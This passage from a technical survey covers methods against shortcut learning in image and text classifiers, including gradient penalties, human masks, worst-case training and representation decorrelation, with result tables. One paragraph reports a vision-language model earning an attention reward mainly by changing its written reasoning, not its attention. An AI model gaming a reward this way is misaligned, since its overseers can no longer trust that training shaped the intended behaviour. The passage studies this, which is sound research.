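The plain penalty favours the model that again relies on the sky, while the weighted penalty favours the one that relies on the bird. A lower penalty can therefore mean less new information. The proof covers only the case in which the existing model, which relies on the sky, stays fixed. When members train together, that model can change too, so the proof does not show that joint training would have the same result.

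Xu and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use gradients. They train a full classifier on everything in the input, divide its predicted probabilities by those of the existing model, and rescale the result. This removes the contribution of $Z_1$ and leaves a classifier based on $Z_2$. The calculation requires every class to be possible for every input, which isn't the case if the sky alone determines the label. It also requires the full classifier to use all the features, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that simplicity bias may prevent ordinary training from producing such a classifier.

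### Orthogonality is easy to reach with images

The counterexamples have two or three inputs, while a standard colour photograph for an image classifier has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. In $D$ dimensions, the squared cosines between a random direction and the $D$ coordinate axes add up to 1, so by symmetry each has an expected value of $1/D$, and the same holds for any other fixed direction. Two random gradients in 150,528 dimensions therefore have an expected squared cosine of 1/150,528, or about 0.000007, and are typically within a fraction of a degree of a right angle.

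A value near zero is thus normal for unrelated vectors and is weak evidence of what the members detect. This also lets members easily reduce the penalty while still relying on the same feature, by adding unrelated components to their gradients in directions in which photographs hardly vary.

Ross and colleagues saw this happen in their 2018 experiments with convolutional networks on MNIST digits. Some pixels, such as those in the corners, are black in every image. A network can attach any weight to such a pixel without changing its prediction for any digit. Suppose two members read the same pixel of the digit with a weight of 1, and each also attaches a weight of $K$ to its own corner pixel. Their gradients are $(1, K, 0)$ and $(1, 0, K)$, and the squared cosine is

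$$\frac{1}{(1 + K^2)^2}.$$

With $K = 10$, this value is about 0.0001, even though the members give identical outputs on all real images. Training can push it closer to zero by making $K$ larger, and Ross and colleagues did find very large gradients on the unused pixels.

Members can also push the unnormalized dot product below zero through unused pixels. If two members put weights of $K$ and $-K$ on the same corner pixel, the dot product equals $1 - K^2$.

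Ross and colleagues describe another failure that does not depend on unused pixels. Two members can split the image like a chessboard, with one using the pixels on the black squares and the other using those on the white squares. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so both members get nearly the same information, yet their gradients are exactly orthogonal because they have no pixel in common. This is the equal-pixel example repeated over a whole image.

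### Comparing gradients in a learned representation

Ross and colleagues concluded that members should be locally independent on the data manifold, the small part of input space that real data occupy. Their remedy was to compress each image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and apply the penalty to gradients with respect to those numbers. The compression can be done by an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. Changing one latent variable then corresponds to a realistic change in many pixels, so no member can respond to one of two equal pixels and ignore the other.

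Ross and colleagues tested this on dSprites, a set of artificial 64 × 64 images of simple shapes. Five factors determine each image: shape, scale, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. For the labelled training set, they kept only images in which scale, horizontal position and vertical position were all above their medians (label 1) or all below them (label 0), so any one of these three factors was enough to predict the label. The test images came from the full range of combinations.

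The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a variational autoencoder, a type whose latent variables follow a simple probability distribution, on all the dSprites images without labels.
2. They froze the encoder.
3. They trained small classifiers on its latent variables, with the penalty on the gradients with respect to those variables.

An ordinary classifier relied on a mixture of the three factors and did only modestly better than chance on test sets where just one of them determined the label. With the penalty, one of the three members learned the rule for horizontal position almost perfectly, and another did the same for vertical position. The third relied mostly on scale and did much better on the scale test than the ordinary classifier, but it was not fully accurate even on the training data.

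The result for scale was weaker because the autoencoder's latent variables separated the two positions from each other but mixed both with scale. A model that used scale alone therefore could not have a gradient orthogonal to those of the position models. This is the mixed-recording problem in latent space. A learned representation helps to the extent that its variables match the features a person has in mind, and the penalty does not ensure that they do.

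The autoencoder was also trained on unlabelled images that included combinations missing from the classifiers' labelled set, such as large shapes at low positions. Ross and colleagues chose this setup to imitate cases where labelled data are more selective than unlabelled data.

### The on-manifold constraint

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues kept the gradients in pixel space and added a penalty that discourages unrealistic ones. They begin from the same diagnosis: equal-sized changes in every direction include many that never occur in natural images. If $P_x$ denotes projection onto the directions in which data vary near the image $x$, each member pays

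$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{manifold}} = \big\| P_x \nabla_x f(x) - \nabla_x f(x) \big\|^2 .$$

This on-manifold constraint is zero when the gradient lies entirely along realistic directions, and it grows with the part of the gradient that lies outside them. The full loss adds the classification loss and this constraint, both averaged over members, to the squared-cosine penalty, averaged over pairs.

They built the projection in two ways. The simpler one uses principal component analysis (PCA) and keeps only the part of the gradient along the directions of greatest variance. The other uses a variational autoencoder. They run the image through the autoencoder and pass the gradient through the same weights, without bias terms, blocking it at every ReLU unit that is inactive for that image. The output is the gradient as the autoencoder would reconstruct it. Because the active units differ between images,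 this version can follow a curved manifold, while the PCA version uses the same flat one everywhere.

In the equal-pixel example, real data vary only along the diagonal. The gradient $(1, 0)$ projects to $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the constraint term is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. This term is zero for both members only if both gradients lie along the diagonal, and then they cannot be orthogonal. The combined loss therefore has no perfect solution with two members, which is correct because the data contain only one feature.

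The constraint does not help with the mixed recording. The data there fill the whole plane, so the projection changes nothing and the shape and sky models still have a squared cosine of 0.5. The constraint rules out false differences but can miss real ones. The covariance weighting handles both cases because it accounts for how strongly inputs vary together, as well as which directions are possible.

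Ross and colleagues had also suggested projecting the gradients first and comparing only the projections. Teney and colleagues could not get small nonlinear networks to train this way, but the method worked with linear classifiers on the features of a frozen network. The softer version, which penalizes each gradient's distance from its projection, was easier to train and tolerated an imperfect model of the manifold.

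### Results on the collages

Teney and colleagues tested the constraint on the four-tile collages, again reporting the best member for each test set. They estimated that the 256-pixel collages vary in about 24 dimensions, and used 24 principal components or 24 latent variables.

| Training | Members | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | Objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
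| Squared cosine | 8 | 99.7% | 50.4% | 51.5% | 50.2% | 63.0% |
| Squared cosine | 1,024 | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% | 71.9% |
| Dot product | 8 | 99.5% | 53.5% | 53.3% | 50.5% | 64.2% |
| Dot product | 128 | 98.7% | 84.9% | 71.6% | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Squared cosine and PCA manifold | 8 | 97.3% | 69.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 72.3% |
| Squared cosine and autoencoder manifold | 8 | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 76.2% |
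| The same, after fine-tuning | 8 | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 84.8% |
| Upper bound | – | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% | 85.5% |

With eight members, the squared cosine penalty alone left every member dependent on the digit. Teney and colleagues plotted the gradients and found that each member relied on a single pixel or a few isolated ones. This is clear evidence that a network can satisfy the penalty without using a new feature. Adding the constraint made the gradients cover whole regions of the image, and four members were then enough to find all four tiles. These networks had no convolutions or other built-in bias towards neighbouring pixels, so the regions must have come from the manifold. The constraint alone gave almost the same accuracy as ordinary training.

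More members can partly make up for the lack of a manifold. With 128 members, the dot product averaged 79.2%, above the 76.2% of eight members with the autoencoder. So before fine-tuning, the constraint helped mainly by requiring far fewer members. It also no longer worked well with more than 24 members. Teney and colleagues had predicted this, because a 24-dimensional manifold has room for at most 24 mutually orthogonal gradients.

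The fine-tuning step raises accuracy from 76.2% to 84.8%. For each image, Teney and colleagues assign every pixel to the member whose gradient is largest there. They then turn off both penalties and continue training each member on images that keep its own pixels and replace the rest with values from other images in the batch. If a member's pixels cover the clothing tile, it trains on images in which only the clothing predicts the label. That is nearly the same training set that produced the upper bound, so it makes sense that accuracy comes close to that bound. The step works only if the features occupy separate pixels. A shape and a texture on the same object would be much harder to divide this way. The published comparison does not include fine-tuned members from the dot-product penalty alone, so it does not show how much of the final accuracy requires the manifold.

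### Why the dot product did worse than before

The 64.2% accuracy for eight members with the dot-product penalty is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, where the same number of members and the same type of penalty averaged 73.7%. Most of the difference comes from the house-number tile, where accuracy fell from 82.1% to 53.5%. The standard deviation between runs on that tile was 6 points, so chance is not a reasonable explanation.

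Teney and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the experiments differed in several ways:

- **Images.** The earlier collages kept one pixel out of each block when they were shrunk. The new ones averaged neighbouring pixels, with added contrast correction and slight noise in the dark areas.
- **Networks.** The earlier members had two hidden layers of 16 units. The new ones had a single hidden layer of 8.
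- **Training.** The learning rate doubled to 0.002, and the number of updates fell from about 13,000 to 10,000.

The smaller networks could still learn the harder tiles. The upper bound, which used the same kind of network, rose from 89.7% to 92.4% for house numbers and from 77.4% to 80.8% for clothing. The new images seem a more likely cause. Averaging makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so members have more ways to get the same information from different pixels of the digit. Smaller networks may also be more prone to settle on a few pixels. No published experiment varies these factors separately, so this remains a guess.

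The difference disappears with many members. On the new collages, 128 members averaged 79.2%, and on the old ones, 96 had averaged 78.5%. But the number of members needed before one relies on something other than the digit did change. Since a modest change in image processing and network size can alter that number so much, a developer should not assume that eight members will be enough on a new dataset just because they were enough on an old one.

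### The manifold brings in extra data

Teney and colleagues fitted the manifold to unlabelled images from both the training and test sets. The test collages combine the tiles freely, so the manifold model could learn from them that the digit can change while the clothing stays the same, which it could not learn from the labelled data.

In the bird example, this means giving the developer unlabelled photographs of birds on lawns and of empty blue skies. Such images are often easy to collect, and Teney and colleagues recommend using a broad collection of natural images. But the method then needs unlabelled images as well as the ordinary labelled examples, so its 76.2% was obtained with more data than the cosine penalty's 63.0%.

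A manifold fitted to the training collages alone might still help. The handwriting of the zeros varies independently of the cars beside them, so even these images contain changes confined to one tile. We don't know how much accuracy this would preserve, but the question matters to any developer who has no images from the conditions where the model will run.

### Whether gradients reveal the features a model uses

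All these methods assume that an input gradient reflects what a model relies on. Teney and colleagues give this as a reason for their penalty and suggest that an expert could choose an ensemble member by inspecting pictures of the members' gradients.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) examines how a classifier's logit gradients can change without changing its predictions. Most classifiers with several classes compute probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds $\nabla h$ to every logit's gradient. Suppose the top logit has the gradient $(1, 0)$. Adding $h(x) = x_2 - x_1$ to all the logits changes this gradient to $(0, 1)$. The original and altered models then have orthogonal gradients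 for the top logit but give the same probabilities on every input, including inputs unlike any real data.

A developer can avoid this particular failure by taking gradients of probabilities, log-probabilities or differences between logits, because $h$ cancels in all three. The log-odds that Ross and colleagues use are one such difference. The sigmoid outputs in the collage experiments also avoid the failure, because shifting a sigmoid's logit changes the prediction.

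Gradients that do affect predictions may still not point to the informative pixels. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests whether they do with DiffROAR. This method ranks the pixels of each image by the size of a trained model's gradient. It then makes one copy of the dataset that keeps only the highest-ranked pixels and another that keeps only the lowest-ranked, and trains a new network on each. The score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. A positive score means that large gradients mark informative pixels. A random ranking scores zero on average.

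For simple fully connected networks, the score was positive on images of house numbers, but on images of clothing it was about the same as for a random ranking. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever the copies kept less than 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. The retrained network might also learn from the pattern of blanked-out pixels, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the pixels' content.

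Shah and colleagues avoid that problem with a more controlled test. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information. Trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern left almost all their predictions unchanged, so they were clearly relying on the digit. Yet their gradients were large on both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients were large only on the digit.

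In this effect, which they call feature leakage, the gradient for one image also marks places where the informative feature appears in other images. They proved a version of it for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, the signal appears in one block chosen at random from a fixed set, and blocks outside that set never contain it. There is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large on every block in the set and zero on the blocks outside it.

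This helps explain why gradient pictures looked so convincing on the collages, where each tile always has the same position. In a photograph, a bird can appear anywhere, so a shape model may have large gradients on an empty patch of sky because a bird could have been there. A viewer of the gradient picture might wrongly conclude that the model relied on the sky.

These results bear less directly on the penalty, which compares the directions of two gradients, because two gradients can be orthogonal even if both are large on the same pixels. Leakage may even be harmless for the penalty, since a gradient that marks every place where a bird could appear still describes a response to birds. The negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are more worrying because, if the largest entries of a gradient fall on uninformative pixels, those entries also dominate the cosine. Training can then reduce the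 penalty by rearranging them while the members continue to rely on the same features.

The type of training makes a large difference. Shah and colleagues also tested networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to their inputs. These networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and their gradients on BlockMNIST were large only on the digit. Earlier researchers had conjectured that such training tilts gradients towards the data manifold, which the on-manifold constraint is also meant to do. Shah and colleagues did not test models trained with that constraint, but DiffROAR could directly test whether it makes gradients more informative.

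## Penalizing features known to be wrong

The gradient penalty between members doesn't account for which differences matter to a person, so members can satisfy it by using different pixels of the same digit. If someone already knows that the sky is a shortcut, it is more direct to mark the sky in the training photographs and penalize the model for responding to it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced this right-reasons penalty a year before local independence training.

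### The mask and the loss

The annotation is a mask $A$ with one entry for every input of every training example. An entry $A_{nd} = 1$ means that input $d$ should not affect the prediction for example $n$, and zero means that the person has no objection to it. The loss is

$$\sum_{n,k} -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

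The first term is the cross-entropy, where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second sums the squared gradient entries at the marked inputs. The third is weight decay. A mask of all zeros gives ordinary training, and a mask of all ones penalizes the whole gradient, as Drucker and LeCun did in 1992.

Ross and colleagues penalized large gradients on inputs that a human-provided mask marks as irrelevant. They decided against rewarding large gradients on relevant inputs because even a relevant input should often have a small gradient far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows the right size in advance. They also chose a soft penalty over deleting the marked inputs because the masks can be imprecise.

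The second term uses the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all classes, which worked best in practice. With two classes, if $p$ is the probability of one class and $z$ its log-odds, this gradient equals $(1 - 2p)\nabla_x z$. The penalty is therefore close to full strength when the model is confident ($p$ near 0 or 1) and vanishes at $p = 1/2$.

Developers usually choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by validation accuracy. That can fail here because the validation set contains the same shortcut, so the model that relies on it most may score best. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the second term is about as large as the cross-entropy. Test accuracy was also highest at this setting in their experiments, and it changed little when the two terms differed by a factor of ten. Much larger values made the cross-entropy negligible and reduced accuracy to chance.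 Most of their experiments used $\lambda_1 = 1{,}000$. The rule needs no OOD examples, whereas Teney and colleagues needed them to choose $\lambda$ for their photographs of activities.

### Results when the shortcut is known

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on small fully connected networks. Their Decoy MNIST dataset adds a grey 4 × 4 square to a random corner of each digit image. The shade of the square depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test set. Penalizing the network's input gradients on the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, the same as on digits without squares.

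Iris-Cancer has 100 examples, each combining four flower measurements with 30 tumour measurements so that the flower species always matches the tumour type. Average test accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test set. A network trained with those measurements masked had almost the same accuracy with and without them.

In the toy colour dataset, each image has 5 × 5 pixels in four possible colours. In one class, the four corners match and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ; in the other, neither is true. Ordinary networks learned the corner rule after every random restart. Masking the corners made them learn the top-row rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data. When every mini-batch included some annotated images, 50 were enough. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a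 mixture of both rules, so a penalty that is too weak can leave it partly relying on a shortcut.

The top-row rule is probably harder, since three different colours can be arranged in 24 ways and four corners can match in only 4. A penalty on input gradients can thus make a network learn a rule that simplicity bias would otherwise keep it from learning, at least when a person has marked the simpler one. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods that train on corrected explanations and found that the right-reasons penalty needed only a few dozen annotations on Decoy MNIST.

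### From a human mask to another model's gradient

The right-reasons penalty and the gradient penalty between members both put first derivatives into the loss, so training with either one requires second derivatives. The right-reasons penalty compares a model's gradient with a human-provided mask, while the penalty between members compares it with another model's gradient.

A mask made from a trained model connects the two. Let $g$ be that model's gradient for a photograph and $h$ the gradient of a new model. Mark the inputs where $g$ is largest,

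$$M_d = 1 \ \text{ if } \ |g_d| \ge c\,\max_j |g_j|, \qquad M_d = 0 \ \text{ otherwise},$$

and use $M$ in place of the human mask. The penalty $\sum_d M_d h_d^2$ then discourages the new model from using the inputs on which the old one relied most. Ross and colleagues often set $c = 0.67$, which tended to mark 2% to 5% of the entries, and they repeated the step to obtain a series of models.

The result is still stricter than orthogonality. If the mask kept the sizes of the entries of $g$ instead of rounding them to 0 or 1, the penalty would be $\sum_d g_d^2 h_d^2$, whereas the squared cosine is based on $(\sum_d g_d h_d)^2$. For $g = (1, 1)$ and $h = (1, -1)$, the first is 2 and the second is 0. Masking forbids models from sharing inputs, but orthogonality allows it if they combine the inputs differently, which is why local independence training could separate $2xy$ from $x^2 - y^2$.

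A human mask can also cover more than a model's gradient would mark. If the old model relies on one pixel of a grey square, its gradient marks only that pixel, and the new model can use the next one. A person would mark the whole square, which stops the new model from switching to an equivalent pixel inside it. The same information could still be available outside the mask. For example, a network with the sky masked could still detect blue light reflected from a bird's feathers.

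The two penalties need human effort at different times. The right-reasons penalty produces a single model, but before training someone has to know the shortcut and which inputs it occupies, and mark it in at least some examples. The gradient penalty between members needs no annotation, but it produces several models, and someone has to judge afterwards which one uses the intended feature. A developer who knows about the sky can simply mask it, but masking can't be used against a shortcut nobody suspects.

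### Automatic masks and shortcuts without a location

Software can do some of the marking. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) takes its masks from the process that made the synthetic images, which records the regions it edited. It penalizes the gradient in those regions, so nobody has to annotate the images. In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) used a vision-language model to locate the digit in each image from a text prompt, then trained a classifier to concentrate on the same place. The classifier reached 96.2% on Decoy MNIST, compared with 99.0% for the right-reasons penalty. But their background prompts included "corner patch", so a person still had to name the shortcut.

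Their other dataset shows a limit of masks. Each digit has its own colour in training, and the test set reverses the colours. An ordinary network and one trained with the right-reasons penalty both scored 0.1%. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so no mask can exclude one and keep the other. Similarly, a mask can rule out the sky in a bird photograph but not the bird's own colour. Yang and colleagues reached 64.9% on the digits by directing the network to a thin band along each digit's outline.

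### When explanations and predictions part ways

The right-reasons approach assumes that correcting a model's gradients also corrects its behaviour. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption on chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and in testing 90% came from the other. The second task was to detect pneumonia, with the direction of the X-ray as the shortcut. A circular mask excluded the edges of the heart images, and boxes drawn by doctors marked the relevant areas of the pneumonia images.

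They compared the right-reasons penalty with four alternatives. GradMask takes the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores and penalizes it outside the relevant area. ActDiff penalizes differences between the network's internal activations for the original image and for a copy with the irrelevant pixels shuffled. A third method trains an adversarial network to tell the activations for the two versions apart, and trains the classifier to make them indistinguishable. The last method simply trains the classifier on the shuffled copies. "Overlap" in the table measures how well the pixels with the largest gradients match the relevant area, where 1 is a perfect match.

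| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Right-reasons penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial network | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

Overlap and accuracy rose together on artificial images with a shortcut in a fixed place, but not on the X-rays. For both heart and pneumonia, the most accurate model had slightly less overlap than the ordinary one. GradMask improved overlap for pneumonia more than any other method, but the model performed no better than chance.

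These results are strong evidence against judging a model by a picture of its gradients. They are weaker evidence about what happens when the right-reasons penalty succeeds, because here it hardly changed the gradients. Viviano and colleagues searched values of $\lambda$ only up to 10, while Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000. The two scales are not directly comparable, however. The differences between hospitals may also extend across the whole image, including the relevant area, where no mask would remove them. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their samples were small and the shifts large.

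Friedrich and colleagues found a similar split on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches are a shortcut. The right-reasons penalty cut the share of the input gradient that fell on the patches from 33% to 17%, but accuracy stayed at about 88%, and none of the six methods improved it. With the patches penalized, the explanations showed another likely shortcut, the dark corners of some images, so penalizing one wrong feature does not ensure that a model will use the right one.

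Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same while a network's behaviour changes. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) reports results by group for a similar set of skin images, in which half of the harmless lesions have a patch. With the right-reasons penalty, the average over the two classes barely changed, but accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1% and accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. The network had stopped treating a missing patch as a sign of cancer, but it also missed more cancers.

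Accuracy can rise even when the annotations are arbitrary, so a gain does not prove that they worked. When Friedrich and colleagues gave one of the other methods arbitrary masks on Decoy MNIST, accuracy rose by 17.8 points, almost as much as the 18.2 points with correct masks. Correct masks mattered much more for the right-reasons penalty, where accuracy rose by 3.3 points with arbitrary masks and 19.9 points with correct ones.

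### Controlling the model between training examples

Heo and colleagues point out that gradients and behaviour can differ because the penalty acts only at the training examples. A function can be flat at each of them and still change in between. For example, $\cos(\pi x)$ has zero slope at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ but falls from 1 to −1 between them. On two-dimensional data, they trained a network to ignore the vertical coordinate. Its decision boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved elsewhere. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, but it can also smooth away useful detail. The gradient penalty between members has the same limitation, since gradients that are orthogonal at the training points may not be orthogonal elsewhere.

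Their alternative changes the marked inputs and requires the prediction to stay correct:

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_d| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + A \odot \epsilon),\, y\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so one version searches for a harmful change, and another, the certified version, computes an upper bound on the harm that any allowed change could do.

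Perturbation is less effective when many inputs are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with $D$ irrelevant inputs that each equal the target and one relevant input with noise of variance $1/K$. With random perturbations, the relevant input gets a weight of $K/(K+D)$. For $K = 10$, this is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant inputs and 0.1 with 90. They therefore combine perturbation with the gradient penalty. On a harder Decoy MNIST, in which the shortcut fills half the image, accuracy on the worst class was 46.2% with the gradient penalty, 47.6% with certified perturbation and 95.0% with both.

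Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, apply the worst-case idea to the gradient itself. They penalize

$$\max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \big\| A \odot \nabla_x f(x + A \odot \xi) \big\|,$$

so the gradient at the marked inputs has to stay small as those inputs change. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test images. Besides Decoy MNIST and the skin lesions, it includes photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, in which the background is the shortcut.

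| Training | Decoy MNIST | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Right-reasons penalty | 85.4% | 64.8% | 63.0% |
| Certified perturbation and right-reasons penalty | 88.1% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| Worst-case gradient, random samples | 88.9% | 66.5% | 78.2% |
| Worst-case gradient, adversarial search | 89.5% | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| Worst-case gradient, certified | 94.7% | 82.3% | 71.5% |

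The worst-case versions usually did better, but some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On the leaves, the standard deviation was 21 points for the right-reasons penalty and 29 for random samples. Heo and colleagues took their leaf test images from the same collection as the training data and replaced the backgrounds with a constant colour. This test directly measures whether a model ignores the background, but not how well it recognizes disease in a field.

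The certified versions do not yet scale to large networks. Heo and colleagues recommend theirs for networks with fewer than four layers, and Ghitu and colleagues report no certified results for ResNet-18 or the language model BERT.

### Language and vision-language models

The adversarial search works with BERT. Ghitu and colleagues planted a shortcut in film reviews, and with ordinary training the model's accuracy on the worst group was 0.1%. The right-reasons penalty raised this to 64.7%, and the worst-case version raised it to 83.0%.

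Most work on text has no planted shortcut. Instead, annotators highlight the words that justify a label, and training encourages the model to rely on them. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether models trained this way do rely on the highlighted words. They trained a sentiment classifier so that the attention weights of its top layer, which determine how much each word contributes there, matched the highlights. Agreement between attention and the highlights rose from 35.6 to 78.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect, and accuracy on reviews from other sources improved slightly. But when they measured reliance with gradients multiplied by inputs, agreement was 50.7 before training with the highlights and 50.6 after, so the accuracy gain may not come from greater reliance on the highlighted words. The lower layers could still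 pass on information from other words even though the top layer had changed.

They then forced the agreement to hold for attention combined across all layers. Other measures of reliance now changed too, one of them from 57.5 to 81.3, as the model relied more on the words people had highlighted. But it generalized worse, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) falling by about 1.5 to 2.5 points on all four outside collections of reviews. The highlights may omit context that a classifier needs. This objection is weaker against masking a known shortcut, which leaves all the other words available.

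Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, used similar attention training on six text datasets and four small language models. The training sometimes improved accuracy on new topics, notably for BERT, but the results were inconsistent across tasks and models.

Attending to the correct part of an image is often not enough for a vision-language model to answer correctly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes models that attended to the correct region, such as a dog's legs, and still miscounted. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports the same problem across several models. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, attention to the correct option correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.34).

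Training on attention can still help, though not always for the intended reason. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for attending to the image regions that its written reasoning mentioned. The model averaged 64.3 on 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 after the same training without this reward. It earned the reward mainly by changing its reasoning, which became about a third shorter and referred to larger regions. When Berger and colleagues held the text fixed, attention to the mentioned regions had not increased in the two attention heads that the reward measured, and had risen only slightly across their layer.

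## Decorrelating the members' internal representations

A mask cannot separate a bird's colour from its shape, but different units in a network's hidden layers can represent the two features. Several researchers have therefore penalized dependence between members' internal representations. This penalty contains no input gradients, so training needs only first derivatives.

### Why units cannot be compared one by one

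The units in a hidden layer have no fixed order. If a developer swaps two units of a trained network, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. But a penalty that compared unit 5 of one member with unit 5 of another would change. In *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024) give this as a reason why plain distances between weights or activations measure similarity poorly. In *DICE*, when Rame and Cord (2021) trained ensembles to increase such distances, accuracy fell.

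One solution is to learn a linear map from one network's activations to the other's and measure how well it predicts them. Another is to compare which images have similar activations in each network, since reordering a network's units doesn't change how similar two images' activations are.

### The Hilbert-Schmidt criterion and kernel alignment

Take $N$ images, and let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the activations of two networks for image $i$. A kernel $k$ is a function that measures the similarity of two vectors, and the simplest is the dot product, called the linear kernel. Each network then has an $N \times N$ matrix of similarities, $K_{ij} = k(u_i, u_j)$ and $L_{ij} = k(v_i, v_j)$. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares them:

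$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}.$$

The matrix $H$ subtracts averages, and the trace multiplies the two centred matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is large when both networks treat the same pairs of images as alike. It also grows with the size of the activations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) removes that effect:

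$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L, L)}}.$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, and here it runs from 0 to 1.

Four photographs of birds are enough to work an example by hand. Each of three networks has one unit:

| Photograph | Wings | Sky | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Light | 1 | 1 | −2 |
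| 2 | Open | Dark | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | Folded | Light | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Folded | Dark | −1 | −1 | 2 |

With the linear kernel, each entry of a network's matrix is the product of its values for two photographs. In A's matrix, $K$, the entry is 1 if the wings are in the same position in both photographs and −1 if they are not. In B's matrix, $L$, the entry is 1 if both skies are light or both are dark, and −1 otherwise.

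Every row sums to zero, so centring changes nothing. The entry-by-entry products in each row are two 1s and two −1s, so HSIC is 0. The matrix for C is $4K$. The entry-by-entry products of $4K$ and $K$ add up to 64, so HSIC is 64/9, or about 7.1. The HSIC of A with itself is 16/9 and that of C with itself is 256/9, so the CKA of A and C is 1. C separates the photographs into the same groups as A, with the opposite sign and twice the scale.

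The linear kernel detects only linear relations. If one unit has the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 and another has their squares, the first determines the second, yet the linear HSIC is 0. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\|u_i - u_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, gives about 0.10 for this pair when $\sigma = 1$, and still gives 0 for A and B. With this kernel, the HSIC of the whole distribution, rather than of a sample, is zero only if the two sets of activations are independent.

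### Staying away from a deliberately biased model

Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, used HSIC to steer a network away from a known kind of shortcut. In their method, ReBias, the developer designs a second network that can use little besides the shortcut, so the shortcut needs no masks or labels. To target texture, they built this second network from small convolutions, so that each unit responds to only a small patch of the image. It could detect patches of blue sky but not the outline of a whole bird.

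If $f$ is the main network and $g$ the biased one, the objective is

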